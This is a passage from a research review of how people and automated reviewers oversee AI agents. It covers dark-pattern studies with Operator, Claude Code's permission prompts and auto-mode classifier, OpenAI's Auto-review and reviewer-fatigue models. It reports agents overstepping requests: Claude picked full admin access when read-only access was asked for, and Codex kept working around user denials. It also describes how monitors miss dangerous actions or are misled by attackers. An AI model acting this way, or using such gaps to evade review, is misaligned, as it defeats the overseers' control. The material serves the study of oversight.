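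Operator leads the work and asks its user about single steps. Before starting work, Magentic-UI shows its user a plan they can edit. A user who tells an agent to open the second search result, and then to put that item in the cart, is leading it one step at a time.

Chen and colleagues compared four strategies. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more reliably than it affected their ability to correct the ones they could see. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

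Going over a plan with the agent first could prevent a problem. Suppose a user wants to subscribe to a video channel. During planning, the user may mention that the channel should not get any personal data, and the agent can then clear the consent box. A user who only watches has to notice the box just before the agent clicks "Subscribe". Dhanorkar and colleagues make a similar distinction in their interviews with developers. They call planning together proactive, and watching the agent and stopping it when necessary reactive.

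### Why intervention rates are hard to compare

Intervention is usually measured as the share of problematic actions that people stopped. Because this measure counts only the problems that arose, it can hide the difference between preventing a problem and stopping one.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent does 100 tasks without a shared plan and takes 40 problematic actions. Half are obvious, such as ordering two packs instead of one, and users stop 16 of those 20. The other half are subtle, such as leaving a consent box ticked, and users stop only 4 of those 20. Now suppose a shared plan prevents 15 of the 40 actions and users stay as alert as before. The table shows what happens if the 15 are all obvious or all subtle.

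| | Problematic actions | Stopped | Intervention rate | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared plan | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Planning prevents 15 obvious ones | 25 | 8 | 32% | 17 |
| Planning prevents 15 subtle ones | 25 | 17 | 68% | 8 |

The users are equally good at spotting trouble in all three rows. The second row looks like the worst supervision if we judge by the intervention rate alone, although fewer problems got through than with no plan. Randomly assigning people to strategies doesn't fix this, because the strategy itself changes which problems are left for them to find.

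When a strategy prevents most problematic actions, the intervention rate is calculated from the few that remain. If only eight occur, one more intervention raises the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

For the person whose data or money is at stake, the last column matters most. A researcher comparing strategies should publish that column alongside the number of problems that arose and the share that people stopped. Zhu and Cai also want tests of oversight to measure detection, the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it took, and how well things recovered afterwards, rather than record only that an approval step existed.

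The result still gives a fair reason to plan with an agent before it starts, but less reason to rely on the plan afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for deploying these agents safely, recommends previewing the plan and confirming steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's usual scope. It also recommends ways to pause the agent or take over from it, since a live page can change faster than a person can correct the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats approval of every action as already hard to sustain, and describes tools that operators can choose from depending on the length and stakes of the task.

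Chen and colleagues also asked participants about their experience. No strategy was best on every measure. Among the differences that depended on context, the clearest were in trust. People who missed errors in the Magentic-UI study were confident, which suggests that more trust is not necessarily an improvement.

### Sixteen websites with one trick each

The other experiment is older and tested only one form of supervision, but its results for each task are more detailed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that push or trick people into something they would not otherwise choose. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services, and put one dark pattern in each. One site quietly added an extra product to the cart at checkout. Another had a consent box worded with so many negatives that it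 was hard to tell whether a tick meant yes or no. A third made users click a button that read "Yes, I am cold-blooded" to cancel a subscription.

Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, with the order varied between participants. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about deception. For the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its text beside the web page. They could pause the recording, but letting it play on counted as approval and skipping it counted as disagreement.

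Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had done best of the six agents they tested beforehand. On its own, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user what to do about the other five.

Supervisors did better than people working alone, though by less than the paper's summary suggests. Tang and colleagues write that supervisors were less likely to be tricked in 14 of the 16 tasks. In their published rates, supervisors did better in ten tasks, tied at 100% in four and did worse in two. The table lists the five tasks on which Operator had stopped to ask and averages the rest with equal weight.

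| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Consent box with confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| Notice that subscribing means sharing data | 25% | 50% |
| Pop-up that demands registration | 40% | 25% |
| Data-sharing clause buried in long terms | 20% | 33% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

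Each single-task percentage comes from about 11 people, so one person's choice moves it by eight to ten points. The drop for the registration pop-up, probably 4 people in 10 against 3 in 12, could easily be chance. The improvement on the pre-ticked box is less likely to be.

The supervisors' 98% on the other 11 tasks is probably due more to Operator's behavior than to their supervision. If the recordings resembled Operator's earlier runs, a participant who let every recording play to the end would have avoided all 11 tricks. The agents also avoided some tricks by luck. One agent, built on GPT-4o, passed over a product with manipulative wording because it had picked the first reasonably priced item, and it never mentioned the wording in its reasoning.

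The five tasks in the upper part of the table are a better test of the supervisors, because in these Operator had left the decision to its user. Supervisors avoided the trick in just over half of those cases. That is better than the 33% for people working alone, but a weak safeguard for decisions about personal data.

Supervisors of a different agent might have had far more to catch. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people did web tasks that contained dark patterns, which misled them in 31.0% of tasks on generated sites and 33.4% on real sites. These rates are close to the 28% average for people working alone in Tang and colleagues' study. The patterns misled agents in more than 70% of tasks. Larger models and models that reasoned more were easier to mislead in these tests, though newer agents may do better.

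### Avoiding the trick by abandoning the task

Supervisors often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from tricks they had not identified. It also left the task unfinished, and Tang and colleagues do not report how many tasks people abandoned.

Participants in the experiment lost nothing by giving up, because they used fictional names and addresses and did not need the paper towels. A user at home would have to start again or do the job by hand. After this happened a few times, the user would probably stop using the agent or stop interrupting it.

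The scoring rewarded this caution, because skipping the task was the only way to avoid the trick in three of the five difficult tasks: the registration pop-up and the two that involved sharing data to subscribe. This rule makes sense for participants who would object to sharing the data, but it also counted as tricked anyone who understood the demand and registered anyway because they wanted to comment on the video. At least one person working alone said they were willing to trade some privacy for a free service. The low scores on these tasks therefore reflect both participants who missed the demand and participants who noticed it and accepted it.

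Similar doubts apply to some of the easy tasks. To pass the one about avoiding a site with a countdown timer, a participant had to buy a product without a timer. A participant could therefore fail by choosing the product with the timer because it was cheaper, or pass without ever noticing the timer.

The reasons participants gave in interviews show that supervisors' success depended little on recognising deception. Tang and colleagues sorted these reasons into categories and counted them. When people working alone avoided a trick, they mentioned recognising that the site was meant to deceive them 22 times, a category that doesn't appear for supervisors. Supervisors most often said that the agent had chosen what they would have chosen (20 mentions) or that they had not noticed the dark pattern because of the pace or the limited view (17 mentions).

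### Pausing a recording and stopping an agent

Using a recording made the participants' job easier because nothing further happened on the page when they paused the video. A live agent may click "Subscribe" before its user has finished reading the sentence above the button, and pausing the agent afterwards does not withdraw the consent. The user has even less time when the agent bundles actions together.

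Recordings also cut out the long waits. A real agent may take several minutes to make a purchase, and its user may well be doing something else by the time the consent box appears. Participants in this study watched eight short videos with a researcher on the call, in a session that lasted about an hour, including the tasks they did alone. The study can't show whether they would have kept watching in everyday use.

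In another respect, the recording made supervision harder, because participants could see only what Operator had put on the screen. They could not scroll down to read the rest of the terms or open a second product to compare prices, which a user of a live agent could do by taking over the browser. Some of the tricks they missed might have been easier to find on a working page. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by working on the live web, but two participants may not see the same live page.

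### Watching the agent's text and the page at once

Supervisors had to follow both the text describing Operator's actions and the page showing the results. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Some relied on the text alone, which is a poor way to catch a dark pattern because a ticked box that the agent fails to detect will not appear in the text.

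The text also left out the reasons for Operator's choices, which participants most wanted to know, so thirteen of them had to guess. One asked why it had picked a certain product and assumed that the product must be the cheapest. While participants were working out the agent's reasons, they were not examining the website.

People also looked mainly at what the agent showed them. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the item Operator selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones", one said. Another participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and realised that the bags might be too small. A shopper who had scrolled through the list would have had some idea of the other options.

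The researchers call this attentional tunnelling and argue that it made people less aware of deception. Their questionnaire is only weak evidence of reduced awareness. When asked after each task whether they had seen a deceptive design, participants answered "No" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. If everyone answered after all eight tasks in each half, the difference is about 12 answers out of 176, which could be chance. Operator may also have avoided some deceptive designs before participants could see them. The participants' own descriptions are better evidence that their attention had narrowed.

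In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect such problems with Bainbridge's argument and with research on situation awareness, the grasp of relevant facts that operators tend to lose when they only watch. They argue that users who watch an agent in real time can catch mistakes early but often can't keep up with it. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, and the participants who kept switching between panels fit its argument well.

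Adding the agent's reasons to the display would help the 13 people who had to guess, but it would also give them more to read while the page changes. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting the reasons on the page itself, as short notes and highlights beside the relevant button or box.

### Seeing a risky action and taking it for routine

Divided attention explains only some of the failures. When supervisors fell for a trick, the researchers recorded three mentions of missing details in the reduced view and two of watching the agent's text instead of the website. The most common explanations, with four mentions each, came from people who saw what the agent did but didn't find it suspicious, because past experience had made the action seem normal or because it matched their own preferences and habits.

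The registration pop-up is the clearest example. Supervisors avoided it less often than any other trick, even though it fills the screen and nobody could overlook it. It works because some websites do require an account before a person can post, which is the reason one participant gave for accepting it.

Chen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their interviews. Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether a risky moment became "legible as requiring judgment" while the agent was working.

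Earlier work had found a similar problem with privacy. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 300 people compared their own replies with an agent's, which gave away private information. Only 85 (28.3%) both identified the leak and prevented it by rejecting the agent's reply. Participants did not have to keep up with a moving screen, so speed can't explain the misses.

Some mistakes are much easier to recognise. When the shop added an extra pack of paper towels to the cart, 70% of people working alone avoided paying for it, as did all the supervisors. The task was to buy one pack, so two was clearly wrong. The instruction to subscribe to a channel didn't mention personal data, so participants had nothing to compare the ticked box with. They would have had to think of questioning it themselves while the video was playing.

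A mistake in the cart also tends to come to light when the parcel arrives, but consent to share data usually has no visible result, so a supervisor who lets an agent accept a data-sharing clause may never learn that they checked too little. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their coding experiment, and several had realised only when something went wrong that they were checking too little. One had been given a reference to an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Another said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped thinking about what the AI was doing.

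Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked about it, for instance before it placed an order. But someone has to decide in advance when the agent should ask, and the agents were poor at noticing tricks. None of the six explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns, and most recognised three or four. Some noticed a trick and carried on. Claude 3.7, for example, noticed that the box for sharing information was already ticked and concluded that it did not need to touch it.

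A fixed rule applies whether or not the agent detects a trick. Operator, for example, stopped at account creation and location requests because its safety policy covered those kinds of action. A developer could add a rule that halts the agent whenever a form contains a pre-ticked box, which a program can often detect from the page's code. The agent would then also stop to ask about many harmless boxes.

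The wording of the question also matters. "Shall I create an account?" invites the answer people give out of habit on every website. A clearer prompt would be "You asked me to post a comment. This site requires your name and email address first. Continue or skip?", which shows that registering was not part of the original request. Participants asked for such help: one wanted the agent to highlight the important terms in a long document, and another wanted to see its three best options before it chose. The most frequent request, with 25 mentions, was for the agent to ask before deciding when it lacked important information.

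A plan could give the user a similar standard for comparison if it included limits as well as steps. If the plan reads only "open the channel, click Subscribe, confirm", the data-sharing box looks like part of the job. Adding "share nothing beyond the email address" lets the user see that the box departs from the plan. If the plans in Chen and colleagues' study consisted mostly of steps, this might be one reason why the plan-based strategies reduced problems but did not help people as much in stopping those that still occurred. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups the same agent and websites, write limits into only one group's plans, and count how often each group stopped the agent at the box.

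## Claude Code's permission prompts compared with an automated reviewer

In the dark-pattern study, people almost always examined an action when Operator asked them about it, but each person supervised only eight tasks. A Claude Code user may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command.

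Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people answer permission prompts and compares them with an automated reviewer. Anthropic used the results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

### How users answer the prompts

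Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% in March. Anthropic suggests that many people click by reflex. That may well be right, but the percentage alone doesn't show it, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI approve about 99% or more of the actions they check in ordinary work.

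Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than permission prompts. Part of the difference is probably because users often reject a plan in order to edit it. The option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change. A plan also describes the user's own project in plain language, whereas a prompt may show a long command that the user could not have written.

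Many users have set Claude Code to show fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, though it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter can run any program, so a rule meant for one harmless script also permits a script that deletes a database. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

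For people in that last group, auto mode adds a check they did not have. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

### One dangerous command for each tester

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

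The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining two counts follow from these:

both blocked = 143 − 6 = 137, which is also 937 − 800

neither blocked = 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
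| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the user and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone, and the user would have to go back to answering every prompt.

The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of the ones it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, and the combined catch rate would still have been only about 90.5%.

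Letting the user override auto mode could be much worse. If users answered as these testers did, only the 137 commands that both the testers and auto mode blocked would stay blocked, a catch rate of 13.0%. A user who knows that auto mode has blocked a command would probably be more careful than the testers, who had no such warning, but the experiment didn't test this.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, since someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because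 testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had little at stake, because the project was artificial and none of the files were theirs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers may therefore have approved commands that they would have refused on an employer's servers. However, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more cautious.

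Low stakes probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if people were three times as careful on their own projects, they would block only about 41% of the commands.

The choice of commands may have favoured auto mode, which checks whether the user asked for an action. A planted command presumably has little to do with the task, whereas a real agent's dangerous action often looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic does not publish the commands or say how many different ones there were, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

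Anthropic was also evaluating a product it was about to make the default, although the vendor ran the sessions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which appeared before the experiment, criticized companies' tests of their own products for covering only one agent on a closed set of cases.

A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of data on false alarms. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but been useless. The testers also answered many harmless prompts, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those they refused or how many auto mode would have blocked, so the catch rates can't be weighed against interrupted work.

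Organisations could use the same design to test their own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless but incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. It argues that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy states. A bank that ran this test would learn its reviewers' catch rate on its own work instead of relying on the 13.6% from a coding study.

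### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on.

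In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, Claude Code took a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity that Anthropic tested. The users were working on their own projects, so an artificial experimental setting can't explain the result.

Users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and engineers who follow this advice put their riskiest work in the manual group. Auto mode also requires a fairly recent model, so the manual sessions may include more work by older models that make more mistakes.

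The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be 72, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic does not publish the totals or any check of the model's grades against human judgement.

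### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described auto mode's design in March 2026, when the feature was new. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. Auto mode also sets aside the user's broad rules allowing Python and similar interpreters, because those rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

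The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. If the first stage would block an action, the model reviews the same record again and reasons step by step before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had stopped.

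The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes the contents of files and web pages so that planted text can't reach it. The classifier therefore never receives the kind of plausible account that misled people in the Magentic-UI studies. The disadvantage is that its input doesn't show where a detail came from. If Claude cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID that Claude looked up from one it invented.

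In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch. To do this, the classifier needed only the user's request and Claude's action, both of which were in its record.

The classifier is less reliable at judging what a vague request permits. Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions while trying to be helpful. The classifier allowed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that came to light afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.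 For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 prompts in which the user's intent was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The tasks included cancelling jobs and restarting services. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others.

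| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the request, March 2026 | 52 | 83% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 94.3% | 0.4%, on the same separate traffic |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 142 | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 1,053 | 89.0% | Not reported |

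Auto mode evidently does much better when the danger is plain than when it depends on what the user meant. It may do better in everyday work than the 19% suggests, because the researchers deliberately made every request ambiguous. Some of the misses may have been edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. The test predates the August version, which has stricter rules and more information about the project. Nobody gave the same requests to human reviewers, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

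A command can also do something that neither the user nor the classifier expects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. Another automated approver blocked both commands after receiving a short report of each one's effects, which showed the source code disappearing in the first case and the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes in the second. The agent then completed the tasks safely, for instance by backing up the database and running only the part of the update that the user needed.

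Reports of this kind had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace. A human reviewer could read one in the time it takes to answer a prompt, and would then judge the command by what it does instead of by its name.

### Blocked actions and the return to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Claude can also ask the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. In runs with no user present, it ends the process instead, according to Anthropic's March post.

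A person therefore sees few of the classifier's decisions. In Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work, but false alarms could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session with 26 harmless actions is

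1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

Users can limit what auto mode approves by writing rules that always bring up a prompt for particular actions. By August, Anthropic had also instructed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was also the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

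The safety figures in Anthropic's post come only from Claude Code, and other kinds of work may be harder to check. Unlike most shell commands, a click does not name the file or server it will affect. If the check in the other apps receives only the user's messages and the bare action, as in the March design, it will have little basis for judging a click.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't reach the network. In manual mode, it needs the user's approval for an action outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides instead.

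Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex found a safer way to continue after a denial | 4 |
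| Codex stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

In manual mode, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox contributed more than the reviewer, since 93% of the actions needed no decision from anyone. The illustration doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so it measures convenience and not safety.

OpenAI tested Auto-review's safety mainly on artificial cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories, or 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional cases it missed were not serious.

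OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it would rarely get in their way. The figure is weaker evidence of good judgement, because users may approve commands they don't fully understand, a problem that Trębacz and colleagues list among the reasons for building Auto-review.

Auto-review considers an action only when Codex requests permission to leave the sandbox, so a model with hidden intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without review. It could also write a request that looks innocent. In OpenAI's tests, people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI therefore warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

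Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with no approval checks and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is therefore much better evidence about the models than about auto mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

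### What users report about their decisions

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. If everyone who reads carefully also recognised a clearly dangerous command, the catch rate would be at least 47.7%, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two groups differ, which may explain part of the gap, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read, and they can read a command without understanding it.

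A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and not reading the requests at all. Tired or rushed users would give the same approvals as users who trust the agent, so Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. In some of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, auto mode's classifier made a related mistake by treating approval of one action as consent to a similar later one. If the user had approved the first action without reading the prompt, the classifier was relying on a decision the user had not really made.

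People pay more attention when the risk is higher. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action and how. This would help users distinguish deleting a backed-up file from deleting the only copy.

A refusal can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The user could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had done what they were trying to prevent in another way. A user who clicks "Deny" might mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", but the button doesn't let them specify which. The same problem arises when auto mode blocks an action and Claude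 tries another approach.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

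Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. This seems plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions would occur without any extra watching, because users who have turned the prompts off can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or to stop it when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons don't suggest that people were mainly guarding against harm. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't measure how often.

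*SWE-chat* (2026), which used data from outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, while Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0–3.2%. This differs somewhat from Anthropic's finding that Claude asked more often than people interrupted, especially on complex tasks. In the *SWE-chat* data, users interrupted or objected to the result after 50.2% of prompts, so most of their supervision came after Claude had replied. Auto mode may delay more of their supervision until then, because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

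Some engineers use auto mode for most of their work but review a few actions manually. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses it for all his own coding but reads each of Claude's comments on a colleague's code before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when Claude is working on production systems. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and nobody has measured their catch rates. But they answer far fewer prompts than the testers did, and those prompts concern systems and colleagues they know.

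## How many flags one reviewer can handle

Review time limits how much one person can handle. In the controlled test of the Magentic-UI displays, participants took nearly four minutes to judge a finished task, so a reviewer working without breaks could judge about 16 an hour. Short prompts take much less time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language prompts, and people took roughly 8 to 12 seconds on each, a pace of 300 to 450 an hour.

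A reviewer's attention will probably give out well before that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers check actions less carefully, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. In Turan's model of this problem, in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), there is a best number of flags to send, and sending more makes the system less safe.

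### Disagreement about what is risky

Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The list leans towards hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised attacks. A few commands look alarming but only delete files the user can easily download again.

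Three reviewers then labelled the same actions. These were not people but a language model that Turan had prompted to act as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of reviewer pairs who give an action the same label. With three reviewers, an action scores 1 if all of them agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if each picks a different label. Pₑ is the agreement expected if reviewers assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. It equals the sum of the squares of those proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

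The three simulated reviewers reached a kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. If the reviewers had used the three labels in the same proportions as Turan did, Pₑ would be about 0.35, and this kappa would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 69% of the actions.

Much of the disagreement concerned how much risk to accept. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the pragmatic reviewer would allow at least 42 actions that the cautious one would delay or stop. But Turan had told the model to be pragmatic in one case and cautious in the other, so the figure of 0.52 is weak evidence of how often human reviewers disagree.

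In Yan's study, an agent asked 34 participants whether it could add $12 travel insurance that they had not requested. Twelve approved and 22 refused, so two participants picked at random would have disagreed almost half the time. In a separate exercise, three people labelled 120 software tools and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. People seem to agree much more on what an action does than on whether it should go ahead.

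Any catch rate depends on who decided which actions were dangerous. An organisation can reduce this problem by writing down what it will accept, for example that an agent may install packages from an approved list but must ask before it changes a live website.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

In Turan's simulation, a monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every action above a chosen threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. At review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

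r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the monitor sends too few actions for review, or if it sends so many that the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
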